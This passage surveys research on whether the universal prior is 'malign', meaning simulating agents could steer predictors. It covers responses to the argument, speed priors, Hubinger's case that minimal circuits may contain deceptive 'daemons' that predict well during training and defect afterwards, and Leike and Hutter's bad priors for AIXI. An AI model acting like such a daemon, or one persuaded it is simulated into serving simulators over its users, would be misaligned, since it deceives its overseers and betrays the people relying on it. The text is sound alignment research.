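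The agents also need to expect that someone will rely on the prior. Mikulik says that much of his doubt comes from this requirement. If people everywhere recognize the danger and refuse to use the prior, the agents gain nothing by influencing it. Xu adds that people who do use the prior could choose their universal machine based on precise details of their own history. Agents elsewhere would then have to simulate that history to identify the machine, and without knowing it they would lose the benefit of the anthropic update. This protection would fail if detailed simulations took little compute or if agents in different universes could coordinate.

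### How large is the advantage?

Steiner was skeptical at first because he thought there were too many complicated worlds to influence and too few simple ones to influence them, but a rough calculation changed his mind.

He estimates that a person receives about 10¹⁶ bits of sensory data in 80 years. The Earth contains about 10⁵¹ electrons, so a program that described the Earth directly would be far longer than the data it had to reproduce. Simulating the whole universe from simple laws might take only a few hundred bits, and describing a simple computer within it might take fewer than a few thousand. The program also needs a large number of bits to specify which of the many similar computers produced the data. In quantum physics, this may include specifying the outcomes of a great many chance events.

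Suppose there are 2²⁰⁰ similar computers. The intended hypothesis needs about 200 bits to pick one out. If only one of them is ever used with the universal prior, agents who search for such uses can pick it out with almost no further bits. If all of them are used this way, the agents also need about 200 bits, and they no longer have an advantage that could offset the bits needed to specify their output channel. By this reasoning, an ordinary user among many may be safe, while the first person to consult the prior on a decision that affects the whole universe is an obvious target. Steiner concludes that the universal prior is malign but that this is "not a big deal", because nobody has a device that can compute it. That reason doesn't settle whether the argument applies to computable predictors.

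Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, also started out skeptical. He calls the reasoner's universe Predictoria and the agents' universe Adversaria, and reduces the question to whether Adversaria's laws are longer than a description of the reasoner's place in Predictoria. Adversaria's inhabitants only look for decision makers, which saves some of the bits needed for that description. But for the argument to work, Adversaria's laws must be simple and lead to intelligent life fairly early, since a very late time may take too many bits to specify. Its inhabitants must care about other universes, have plenty of computing power, and perhaps coordinate with agents elsewhere. Predictoria must be computable, and its reasoner must be able to work out something about what Adversaria's inhabitants want.

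Wei Dai, who proposed UDASSA, suggested to Wyeth that Adversaria and Predictoria might have the same laws and differ only in their starting conditions. Adversaria could run a trillion copies of Predictoria. If each copy had about as much weight as the original, together they would far outweigh it. Wyeth denies that a trillion copies must have a trillion times the weight of one. As with observers in an infinite universe, the total weight depends on the length of the shortest programs that can locate them.

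Wyeth also expects the danger to decline over time. A malign hypothesis has to specify when the agents intervene, and fewer than 2ᵏ moments have descriptions shorter than k bits, so moments with short descriptions become rare in a long history. But they become rare slowly, and the reasoner might worry about Adversaria for many years, especially around important decisions. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

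## Is it a mistake to give such hypotheses weight?

A hypothesis isn't wrong just because it contains scheming agents. If somebody were running a reasoner's world and planned to interfere with it, the reasoner would want to know. Wyeth was skeptical of Christiano's argument for this reason. He thought that if the universal prior gives a serious chance to being in a simulation, people should take that chance seriously too, and that no attack has taken place.

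People who think something goes wrong disagree about the cause. Some argue that any good reasoner should suspect it lives in a simulation, so the problem isn't specific to the universal prior. Others blame the universal prior because it doesn't account for the physical machine that has to run it.

### An honest oracle

The first diagnosis builds on Nick Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument. If advanced civilizations run enough simulations of people like us, then most people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and we probably do too. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) applies the argument to a predictor that need not use the universal prior.

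In his story, humanity has a superintelligent oracle that always tries to predict honestly. Neighboring aliens demand territory. The humans ask the oracle how likely their President is to approve of the outcome ten years later if they go to war, and how likely if they give in. By any normal calculation, the humans would win the war, and the aliens' demands are unjust. But the oracle calculates that simulating only an oracle and its incoming data, without the surrounding galaxy, would take little computing power. There could be millions of such simulations for every real crisis, so the oracle concludes that it is probably in one.

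The oracle then considers why anyone would run such simulations. One natural reason is to influence real oracles that reason this way. It estimates that the aliens' values are more common than humanity's among civilizations across the universe. So it expects the simulators to show it a satisfied President if the humans give in and an unhappy one if they fight. It reports that giving in is more likely to win approval, and the humans hand over their planets.

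The guess about the simulators' values is the weakest step. Commenters objected that simulators could just as easily want the opposite. Humans who had won the war might run simulations of their own to cancel the effect. Matolcsi agrees the step is speculative, but says all simulators would like humanity to give power to an AI that works out what simulators want and then serves them.

In an infinite universe, "most observers" has no meaning until someone assigns weights to observers, and Matolcsi thinks the universal prior is needed only for this step. His simulators outweigh the real world by running many copies, whereas Christiano's could outweigh it with one copy if a short program can find that copy. Matolcsi also thinks it doesn't matter that nobody can compute the prior, since an oracle needs only reasonable guesses about who else exists.

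### Probabilities and stakes

Matolcsi blames the disaster partly on people and oracles having different evidence about whether they are in a simulation designed to influence oracles. A farmer on a surrendered planet protests that his world is probably real, because nobody who wanted to influence oracles would simulate a poor farmer's life in such detail. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed, but it has received only one sentence from him.

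One could require the oracle to assume that the humans are as real as it is. Matolcsi thinks this would not be enough, because simulating everyone on Earth may still take few resources compared with the prize. He thinks the humans' main mistake was asking for a probability instead of asking which choice had the higher expected value.

Suppose there are 1,000 simulations for each real crisis. War wins the President's approval only in the real crisis, and giving in wins it only in the simulations. Giving in has a 99.9% chance of winning approval. But if the real decision matters a million times as much as a simulated one, war has about 1,000 times the expected value of giving in. Matolcsi reasons this way about himself. He thinks he may well be in a simulation that will end when he finishes writing, perhaps with a thank-you message in the sky. But he would not bet $100 on seeing the message,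 because money would be worthless to him if he won.

Simulators can still influence an agent that reasons like this by offering it something valuable in their own world, which Matolcsi regards as a fair deal.

A commenter pointed out that calculating expected value also requires a prior over worlds. The remedy therefore works only if the ratio of the real stakes to the simulated stakes is larger than the odds in favor of the simulation. In the invented camera example, the malign hypothesis was favored by 50 bits, so the real decision would have to matter more than a quadrillion times as much as the simulated one.

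### Ruling simulations out

Another response is to deny that simulation hypotheses deserve much weight. In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, Wolfgang Schwarz compares them to the hypothesis that everything will turn into plum jam tomorrow, which fits all our evidence so far but gets a negligible prior from a rational person. He thinks simulation hypotheses should get a negligible prior too, because they involve either deceptive experiences or a hidden layer of reality that we have no reason to posit. He also thinks that most programs that simulate a person would produce experiences more chaotic than ours. He admits that his argument begs the question against someone who believes we are in a simulation, but he sees no need to argue from premises a skeptic would accept.

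He adds that simulation arguments tend to be self-undermining. Like the argument that we are Boltzmann brains, they rely on physics, but their conclusions give us reason to doubt how we learned it. Schwarz blames this on the assumption that a person is equally likely to be any of the beings with experiences like hers. The philosopher David Chalmers holds that tables and trees could be real even inside a simulation. If Chalmers is right, much of our knowledge would survive. Schwarz concedes that believing in the simulation might then be coherent, though he still finds it implausible.

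If a predictor's designers divide the weight of every simulated world by a million, they remove only about 20 bits of the malign hypothesis's 50-bit lead. Setting the weight to zero would remove the whole lead, but no later evidence can raise a prior of zero. The designers would also have to build the penalty into the prior. If they only included an instruction to ignore simulations in their question, simulators could put the same instruction in their copies and still reward the answer they wanted.

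### A machine that does not expect to exist

Wyeth changed his mind after conversations at a conference, and he gives the second diagnosis in his article. The universal prior considers programs that print the reasoner's observations, but it doesn't favor programs in which those observations reach a machine that makes predictions. Anything that makes predictions about our universe is presumably part of that universe. Wyeth thinks this gap may explain the simulators' advantage in locating the reasoner.

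He compares the result to an argument for God. A person who thinks of her mind as separate from the physical world may find it surprising that she is a thinking being rather than a rock. She might conclude that a thinking creator made the universe because He cares about beings like Himself, and that she had better find out what He wants. Someone who already expected to be a thinking being would have less to explain.

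Wei Dai's version, in which the simulators' universe (Adversaria) has the same laws of physics as the reasoner's (Predictoria), does not seem to need this mistake. The simulators build physical replicas of Predictoria with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events. Writing K(x | P) for the number of bits needed to describe x to someone who already knows the laws P, the two lengths are roughly:

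real Predictoria = K(P) + K(its starting conditions | P) + bits to locate the planet

replica = K(P) + K(Adversaria's starting conditions | P) + bits to locate the replica

The laws cancel out, and the nanobots and the simulators' technology add no bits of their own because they develop from Adversaria's starting conditions. Dai has to assume that civilizations like Predictoria fairly often go on to build such replicas. But a reasoner that knew it was a machine would still have to ask whether it was in the original or a replica, so this version fits the first diagnosis better.

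Dai also suggests that the simulators could abandon each replica soon after interfering with it and start another from an untouched record. The replicas would then keep their share of the weight even though the people of Predictoria kept seeing nothing unusual. Wyeth still expects the danger to fade over time.

Some of Wyeth's conditions for a successful attack are hard to meet together. Intelligent life has to evolve in Adversaria, because if the program contained a ready-made description of intelligence, the same description could locate the reasoner in Predictoria directly. Yet life also has to appear early, and Wyeth thinks the simple ways to speed it up amount to writing intelligence into the program. A complicated Predictoria makes the attack harder, because the simulators must run more simulations to include it. Wyeth also suspects that caring about universes one can never visit is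 a philosophical mistake. Simulators in different universes may also find it hard to coordinate, because none of them can calculate the universal prior, which may leave them unable to predict one another.

### Telling the reasoner what it is

If the second diagnosis is right, the obvious remedy is a reasoner that represents itself as a physical thing. The Alignment Forum's *Naturalized Induction* describes the open problem of finding an algorithm that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world it models. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is one later attempt to solve it.

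In the invented figures for the camera, the intended hypothesis needed 200 bits to find and read the camera, while the agents needed only 80 to choose it. If such a reasoner could take for granted that its data feed an important prediction, the intended hypothesis would also need only about 80 bits for the camera. Its total would fall from 300 bits to 180, below the malign hypothesis's 250.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the environment as a computation that simulates the agent, and measures program length with that environment as the universal machine. A theorist studying the agent from outside therefore doesn't have to choose a machine arbitrarily. But the agent would need to know its world's laws before it could use a prior based on this measure, and those laws are among the things it is trying to learn.

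A reasoner that knows it is a machine also has to work out which machine it is. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case where people give such a reasoner a sensor record and ask it to predict what someone in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. Aliens elsewhere in the same universe could build many copies of the reasoner, give them the same record, and follow it with a manipulative message. If there were 999 such copies for each real one, and the reasoner gave them all equal weight, it would predict the aliens' message with 99.9% confidence, which would put it in the same position as Matolcsi's oracle.

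Instead of running simulations, the aliens could use real planets as "zoos", let life develop there as it did on Earth, and use nanobots to change what the person in the room writes. A ban on simulated worlds would not cover these planets. A long and detailed record would not protect the reasoner either if zoos produced such records as often as natural planets do.

One could give more weight to machines whose predictions affect more of the universe, since a natural Earth may have a larger future than a zoo. But the designers would have to say which parts of the universe matter before the reasoner had learned anything about it. If they wrongly counted a worthless region as important, the aliens could give it to the zoos. A commenter replied that an agent with the right utility function would weigh the stakes correctly without a special rule, but added that if the agent learns its utility function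 by observing a human teacher, aliens who can distort its predictions about the teacher can also distort what it comes to value.

### Refusing to respond

Simulators gain nothing by copying an agent they can't influence. A commenter on Wyeth's article therefore proposed that an agent should never do what such simulators want. If they foresee this, they won't reproduce its observations. Their hypothesis will then fail to match the data, and the agent will lose nothing by following this policy.

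Another commenter objected that an agent needs a model of its situation before it can apply any policy, and that it gets this model from its prior. A malign hypothesis may look to the agent like an ordinary belief that most of the available actions would end in disaster. The agent might suspect that some of its beliefs are traps, but that suspicion would come from the same prior.

The first commenter answered that the agent's beliefs should account for its own policy, and that given that it would refuse, the probability that simulators have copied it in order to influence it is zero. This requires reasoning about what would be true if a fixed decision procedure gave a different output. Philosophers call such cases logical counterfactuals, and the commenter conceded that nobody has a formal theory of them.

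The policy also depends on simulators being able to predict it. If they make threats anyway, an agent that refuses will at least find out whether the threats are real. Wyeth notes that an agent can learn from a promise when the reward fails to arrive, but a threat may remain credible for longer because an agent that always complies never tests it. A pure predictor, such as Matolcsi's oracle, has no demands to refuse, so its users would have to refuse instead, and they might see only a probability.

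### Predicting oneself

Meulemans and colleagues change what counts as a hypothesis. In AIXI, an ideal agent Hutter proposed in 2000, a hypothesis describes only the environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. In their framework, Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence, a hypothesis is a whole "universe", a program that generates the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent therefore predicts its own behavior, and its choices give it evidence about the world. If it plays a game against an exact copy of itself, its decision to cooperate is evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

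For this to work well, the agent's hypotheses should include universes that contain the agent. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies an agent that uses the ordinary universal prior to predict both its actions and its observations. The agent's planning is too hard for any program among its hypotheses to reproduce, so none of them describes its own behavior, and it fails to learn some sequences.

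Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by giving every program access to an uncomputable device that answers questions about the prior's predictions. For instance, a program can use it to check whether the prior gives a probability above 0.7 that the next bit is a 1, given a certain history. The device's answers depend on the prior, which depends on programs that use the device. The researchers prove that a consistent set of answers exists, as long as the device may answer at random when the probability is exactly 0.7.

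This repairs part of the fault that Wyeth identified, since the class now includes worlds in which something uses the predictor. But those worlds get no extra weight for that reason. A program's weight still depends on its length, and the program still has to pick out one agent's history from everything else in its universe, so the intended hypothesis would still need its 200 bits to find and read the camera. The simulators could even use the device to work out what a user of the prior will predict, which they can't do exactly in a computable universe, and it might help them coordinate with other simulators. The device would also help the intended hypothesis, which could now predict what happens after people consult the prior.

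The framework also lets an agent reason about refusal without logical counterfactuals. When the agent considers refusing a demand, it sets aside every universe in which it complies, including those in which simulators copied it because they knew it would comply. But it must still consider universes in which it refuses and suffers for it. Meulemans and colleagues warn that such an agent may treat any departure from its usual behavior as evidence that it lives in a bad universe, and so never find out that it is wrong.

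No real machine could run these agents, and all the agents in a universe have to share the same device. Meulemans and colleagues think practical approximations, such as neural networks, will probably leave the true universe out of the class, and they don't know how much of the benefit would remain.

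## Does the argument apply to predictors with limited computing power?

Nobody can compute the universal prior, so the argument about malign hypotheses matters in practice only if it also applies to predictors that run on real hardware. Nostalgebraist thinks it doesn't apply to them, and thinks the reason also weakens the original argument.

### What can the agents simulate?

Agents in a computable universe can't exactly simulate someone who uses the universal prior, so they would have to simulate people who use a computable substitute. Nostalgebraist sees two problems with that.

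One difficulty is delay. The agents can influence the substitute only if it runs the program that generates their universe. Their simulation of its user then contains a copy of their history, which runs slowly because the computer simulating it is only a small part of their universe. If the copy runs a thousand times more slowly than the original and the agents evolve in year 10 billion, the copy reaches that year only in the original's year 10 trillion. By the time the agents see the simulated user read a message from their universe, they will have sent that message long before. They could guess that a channel someone has read once will be read again. But to choose a useful message, they would have to forecast events far beyond the point their simulation has reached.

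The other problem is that people choose a substitute for the universal prior because it is practical to compute. Someone with a deadline has to ignore programs that take too long, and will probably favor fast programs among the rest. The agents' program is short but very slow, since it has to simulate whole galaxies before it makes its first prediction. The agents therefore have little or no influence on the faster substitutes, even though they can reason about them. They can influence the universal prior, but they can't reason about it well enough to use that influence.

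A commenter replied that a malign hypothesis needs only to be more efficient than the predictor that contains it. If a predictor already made the best possible use of its computing time, no program inside it could gain weight by predicting better, but the predictors people build are much less efficient than that. The commenter also thought the agents could manage without a full simulation, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess how it decides whom to trust without simulating it.

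### Do small errors stay small?

The same commenter proposed treating the agents as if they could compute the prior exactly, because theorists often study an ideal case first and correct for the differences later. Nostalgebraist answered that an ideal case can be misleading even when the differences are tiny. For example, air has very little viscosity, but enough to create a thin layer of slow air along an airplane's wing, so a theory that sets the viscosity to zero gets the forces on the wing wrong. The agents' approximation of the prior contains simulated agents who use a rougher approximation, which contains agents who use a still rougher one. The errors might stabilize or might grow at each level.

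The commenter replied with the example of chess programs, which have to model an opponent who is modeling them. Such a program can play quite well even if it treats the moves deep in its search as random. The commenter concluded that the errors probably stay small, but was not very confident.

One could avoid approximation by giving every program the uncomputable device that Meulemans and colleagues use, which answers questions about the prior's predictions. The agents might then learn which message they are going to send and send a different one. A second commenter argued that the only consistent answer would then be a random one, so the message would be noise. The first commenter replied that other cases leave more structure. If only two of 2¹⁰⁰ possible messages are consistent, the message is fixed except for one bit. But nothing in the setup lets the agents choose between the two, and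 both commenters agreed that the question needs a formal model.

### Charging for time

The most direct way to favor fast programs is to include running time in the prior, as *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) proposed. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) explains that this prior starts from the assumption that all the things that take more than t steps to compute should together have a probability at most proportional to 1/t.

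A random process defines this prior. A machine starts with an allowance of one step. When it exceeds the allowance, it tosses a coin. Heads doubles the allowance, and tails ends the run. Whenever the machine needs another bit of its program, it chooses the bit by coin toss and halves the allowance. The prior probability of a string is the probability that the machine's output begins with it. Each program bit therefore halves a program's probability twice, once when the coin chooses the bit and again when the machine needs heads to restore its allowance. Doubling the running time halves the probability only once.

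Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study this prior, which they call S_Fast, and introduce a variant that charges for each program bit only once:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x)

The sum is over the programs p that print x, where ℓ(p) is the program's length and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes. Up to a constant factor, S_Fast has the same formula with 2^(−2ℓ(p)) in the numerator.

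Suppose a 100-bit program generates the data and takes n² steps to print n symbols. After a million symbols, the program's weight in S_Kt is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ divided by 10¹², so the predictor's total log loss is at most about 140 bits. This limit grows with the logarithm of n, whereas the universal prior's limit stays at 100 bits. If the program instead takes 2ⁿ steps, the limit under S_Kt is 100 + n bits, which is worse than giving every symbol a probability of 1/2. The guarantee is therefore useful only for worlds that are fairly quick to compute.

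Filan and colleagues also prove a result for random data whose probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length. Over n symbols, a predictor using S_Kt makes, in expectation, at most on the order of √(n log n) more errors than one that uses the true probabilities. They have no such result for S_Fast and suspect none exists. A program that prints a record of coin tosses has to contain the tosses, and S_Fast penalizes the program twice for the length they add.

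### Would a malign hypothesis still lead?

In the invented camera example, the intended program took 300 bits and the malign one took 250. Suppose the intended program needs 2⁴⁰⁰ steps to simulate the universe up to the end of the camera's record. The malign program needs 2⁴¹⁰, because its agents have to run simulations of their own. A third program models only the camera and the room around it. It takes 500 bits, because it has to store facts that the intended program derives from physical laws, but it needs only 2⁶⁰ steps. The last three columns show each program's penalty in bits under each prior, and the program with the lowest penalty has the most weight.

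| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Universal prior | S_Kt | S_Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 300 | 2⁴⁰⁰ | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Malign | 250 | 2⁴¹⁰ | 250 | 660 | 910 |
| Room only | 500 | 2⁶⁰ | 500 | 560 | 1,060 |

With S_Kt, the room model leads by 100 bits. With S_Fast, the malign hypothesis leads again, because the doubled length penalty hurts the longer room model more than the time penalty helps it. So a speed prior does not automatically remove malign hypotheses.

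Under a speed prior, either a simulation of the universe or a model of the room could be more probable, depending on the real figures. The penalty for running time is only its logarithm, so even 2⁴⁰⁰ steps add just 400 bits, and a room model that had to store a million bits of facts would be far less probable. But known methods for simulating quantum physics on an ordinary computer can take time that grows exponentially with the number of particles. If no faster method exists, the penalty for simulating a universe would be far larger than the penalty for storing the facts about a room.

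Under the universal prior, a malign hypothesis that predicts perfectly keeps its lead no matter how much data arrives. More data can reduce that lead under S_Kt. Filan and colleagues prove that as a sequence grows, S_Kt gives a vanishing share of its weight to programs whose running time grows faster than that of the fastest programs that print the sequence. But a program that is always ten times slower than its rivals loses only about 3.3 bits, however long the sequence.

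The penalty for computation time also applies to the intended hypothesis. If the world is slow to compute, a speed prior favors false accounts of it. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* suggests a reason to accept this penalty. A "Great Programmer" with limited resources would run all possible universes by the fastest method, so most observers at any given time would be quick to compute. Readers who see no reason to believe in such a programmer can object that physicists accept theories whose consequences take a very long time to calculate.

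Speed priors are computable, but no machine could use them in full. Filan and colleagues' methods take exponential time to compute S_Fast and doubly exponential time to compute S_Kt. They also use a version of Putnam's argument to show that no algorithm can compute either in polynomial time. Their search would need about 2⁵⁷⁰ steps to reach every program with an S_Kt charge of at most 560 bits, including the room model.

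### A strict limit on length and time

A simpler predictor lists every string of exactly L bits, runs each as a program for at most T steps, and gives them equal weight. Each string has a weight of 2^(−L), so by the usual bound for mixtures, the predictor's total log loss is at most L bits more than that of the best program on the list.

This prior gives every string equal weight, but it still favors short programs. If a machine reads only the first 250 bits of a string, all strings that share those bits give the same predictions, and together they have a weight of 2⁻²⁵⁰. A program that reads 300 bits has a weight of 2⁻³⁰⁰, so the malign hypothesis keeps its 50-bit advantage whenever T is large enough for both.

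The time limit matters more. If L is 500 and T is 2¹⁰⁰, only the room model finishes, and the malign hypothesis has no influence. If T is 2⁴²⁰, all three finish and the malign hypothesis gets the most weight. A limit of 2⁴⁰⁵ would exclude the malign program and keep the intended one, but nobody knows whether such a range exists in practice or where it lies. More computing power brings the predictor closer to the universal prior, including its faults.

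The predictor is also not guaranteed to predict well when patterns require longer or slower programs. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) uses a speed prior with programs of fixed length and notes that this version is not guaranteed to approach the full speed prior. Filan and colleagues describe a more efficient method, published by Vladimir Vovk in 1989, that runs in polynomial time. Its user must set in advance how fast program length and running time may grow with the data, and the method can fail on any process that exceeds those limits.

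### Can the smallest circuit have its own goal?

Engineers build predictors by training neural networks, not by running lists of programs. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training changes the parameters until the network predicts well. A network of fixed size does a fixed amount of computing each time it runs, far too little to simulate a universe. But it might contain something simpler that would cause the same harm, an optimizer that predicts well during training in order to pursue a different goal later.

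In *Open question*, Christiano called such an optimizer a "daemon" and asked whether the smallest circuit for a task could contain one. A circuit here is a set of logic gates without loops, so its size measures how much computing it does. There is some reason to hope that the smallest circuit can't contain a daemon, because a daemon has to work out whether training is over before it can decide how to behave, and this takes gates that a circuit that only does the task doesn't need. This reason doesn't apply to the universal prior, which doesn't penalize the extra computation.

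The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that this hope can fail. Some tasks include their own training data, such as "classify this image using these labeled examples". Hubinger assumes that, for a large enough set of such tasks, the smallest circuit first searches for a good policy, much as a machine learning system does, and then runs the policy it finds. He also assumes that the search finds a deceptive policy on at least one task. He then combines the tasks into a single task that gives the circuit one of the original tasks at random. The smallest circuit for this combined task is the same as before, so it sometimes runs the deceptive policy.

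A small circuit that searches for policies need not find small ones, even though the circuit itself has nothing unnecessary in it. For example, if it searches for short programs, it may have the same problem as the universal prior.

A commenter noticed that the proof would work equally well for any feature of a circuit's behavior, not just deception, so its conclusion depends on whether the two assumptions are true. Another commenter doubted the first assumption, arguing that if the smallest circuit has no gates to spare for deception, it should have none to spare for a search either, and should just contain the policy that the search would have found. Hubinger replied that a circuit can't store a separate answer for each of a very large number of tasks. For example, it is hard to find the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped curve by any better method than following the slope downhill.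 The second commenter agreed that a table of answers would be too large, but expected good rules of thumb to take up less space than a general search.

In a different example, the daemon is in the data. Suppose engineers train a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. The opponent knows that the later games will differ from the training games, so during training it imitates another player whose strategy has a tempting but exploitable best reply. The smallest circuit that predicts these moves may have to contain the opponent's reasoning. The engineers win the training games but lose the later ones.

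Even if the smallest circuits were safe, ordinary training doesn't select for them. Developers usually fix the size of the network in advance, so an honest network and a deceptive one take about the same time to run.

### A better prior inside a worse one

Christiano later argued that the underlying problem is using a prior that could be improved. Given enough data, any universal prior does nearly as well as any computable prior, but it may do so by giving weight to a program that works out a better prior and uses it. For example, an intelligent agent could find a better prior by considering only worlds that explain its own existence, which excludes most programs.

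Suppose such a program takes 1,000 bits to write and predicts better than the rest of the mixture by 0.01 bits per symbol. After 100,000 symbols it has made up for its length, and after another 1,000 the odds in its favor are about 1,000 to 1. If the outer prior already predicted as well as the program, the program would never catch up. This is another form of the commenter's reply to nostalgebraist, and it doesn't require the program to simulate anyone.

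A program can predict better without being malign, but Christiano also argues that the simplest good predictors will probably pursue goals, and that many different goals would give an agent a reason to predict well while someone is checking its predictions. He thinks this applies to neural networks too, since their prior also doesn't match what people believe. He is unsure how serious the problem is in practice. He would prefer to solve it by giving the original system a prior so good that nothing inside it can do better, but nobody has shown how to do this for a large network.

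### How much is a network like the universal prior?

If networks closely resembled the universal prior, results about one might transfer to the other. Sterkenburg lists several recent papers that connect the two. One of them, *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya et al., 2024), approximates the universal prior in the usual way, by limiting the number of computing steps. The approximation improves as the limit rises.

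Sterkenburg looks most closely at a 2025 experiment by Mingard and colleagues. They filled a network with random parameters many times and recorded which function it computed each time. The functions were Boolean, meaning they turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a single yes or no. Simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones. A function's probability roughly followed 2^(−K), where K is its length under a common compression method, used as a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. This held for different ways of choosing the random parameters.

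Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be important but doubts that it links networks to the universal prior. Every probability distribution corresponds to some method of compression, so a network's prior always favors what is simple by some standard. In his view, researchers should ask which data this particular preference suits, and they can't use the theory of universal prediction to answer that.

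Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, prove a more exact connection between the universal prior and Bayesian learning in models with continuous parameters, including models like neural networks in which many different settings give the same predictions. They construct a single program that picks a region of the parameter space at random, narrows it as the data arrive, and generates each observation from the center of the current region. This program gives any data a probability within a factor of about 5 of the one Bayesian learning gives. Because the program has a fixed length, the universal prior's total log loss exceeds the Bayesian learner's by at most a constant.

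For large amounts of independent data, that learner's loss exceeds that of the best parameter setting by roughly λ log n. The learning coefficient, λ, acts as a count of the parameters that matter, and in ordinary statistical models it is half the number of parameters. With a million observations, the extra loss from learning the parameters is about 200 bits for a model with λ = 10 and about 1,000 bits for one with λ = 50. Both the universal prior and Bayesian learning therefore favor a kind of simplicity.

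But the bound shows only that the universal prior can predict nearly as well as this kind of learner, not that the learner shares the universal prior's other hypotheses, including the malign ones. It also applies to exact Bayesian learning, while engineers train networks by making many small adjustments to one set of parameters. Neither this theorem nor the experiment with random parameters shows whether a simulated civilization could steer a network's predictions.

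A capable network might not need to simulate a civilization to be influenced by one. Another commenter on nostalgebraist's post suggested that a general reasoner could work through Christiano's argument in the abstract, conclude that it is probably in a world that such a civilization controls, and act on that. The commenter doubted this would happen to an AI developed from today's language models. An AI able to follow the argument should also be able to recognize it as an attempt at manipulation and refuse to respond, as people can.

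## How can a bad universal prior mislead an agent that acts?

A predictor finds out what happened whether or not it guessed correctly. Forecasting rain, for example, doesn't change the weather the forecaster sees. An agent sees only what follows from the action it takes, so a false belief about an action it avoids can last forever. A poor choice of universal machine adds only a limited number of bits to a predictor's total loss, but it can make an agent act badly forever.

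### AIXI

Hutter's AIXI combines the universal prior with expected utility. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis ν is a program that gives probabilities for the percepts that would follow any sequence of actions. AIXI's beliefs are the universal prior's mixture with actions added:

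ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w(ν) × ν(percepts | actions), with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

A policy π is a rule that picks an action for every possible history of actions and percepts. Its value in an environment ν is

V(π, ν) = E[γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …] / (γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γₜ is a discount factor that sets how much the agent cares about that step. The discount factors have a finite sum, so the value is a weighted average of rewards and, like them, lies between 0 and 1. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in the mixture ξ. Because no reward exceeds 1, none of the failures that Leike and Hutter found in AIXI comes from unlimited payoffs.

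AIXI has no special rule for exploring. It experiments when it expects the information to bring enough reward later, and stops once it is sufficiently certain (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*). The prior therefore affects whether an experiment looks worthwhile. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but it may never learn what rewards another policy would have brought.

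### A prior that makes every action equal

Leike and Hutter construct two universal priors that make AIXI behave badly in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). The first applies to an agent with a finite lifetime, which cares only about its first m steps.

Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary universal machine and build a second one, on which every program begins with a key of m bits. The second machine combines the agent's actions with the key by "exclusive or" before passing them to the rest of the program. A 1 in the key reverses the agent's action at that step, and a 0 leaves it unchanged.

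The universal prior fills the program tape with uniformly random bits, so every key is equally likely. Whichever action the agent takes, the program receives 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the program gives a reward of 1 when it receives 1 and no reward when it receives 0, both actions have an expected reward of 1/2. The agent can work out the first bit of the key from the first reward, but it can't use that bit to predict the second. Its actions therefore don't affect the percepts it expects during its lifetime, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's choices depend only on how it breaks ties.

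This machine is strange because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. The result also fails if the agent's lifetime exceeds the length of the key. The second construction is more worrying because it also works for agents that live forever.

### A prior that punishes disobedience

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers at each step. Lever A gives a reward of 0.1 each time and lever B gives 1, but the agent has never tried B. It is 95% confident that pulling B leads to zero reward forever after, and it assigns the other 5% to the truth, that B always gives 1. It therefore expects pulling B to yield 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 per step. Pulling A forever yields 0.1 per step, so the agent pulls A.

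Each pull of A gives a reward of 0.1, as both hypotheses predict, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. After a million pulls of A, the agent is still 95% confident that B leads to disaster. Because of this belief it never pulls B, although a single pull would correct the belief.

Leike and Hutter prove that a universal prior can have this effect for any computable policy π. They call it the dogmatic prior, because fear of "hell" (zero reward forever) makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology. They define an environment ν that gives the same percepts as ξ while the agent follows π, and sends it to hell at its first departure. Then they choose a small threshold ε and form a new mixture:

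ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The definition of a universal prior allows the weights to sum to less than 1. Every hypothesis in ξ still has positive weight, so ξ′ is also universal.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so the agent's confidence in ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). Departing from π yields a reward of 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent will therefore follow π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. In the lever example, ε = 1/19, or about 0.053. If lever A's reward fell to 0.04, the agent would have little to lose and would try B.

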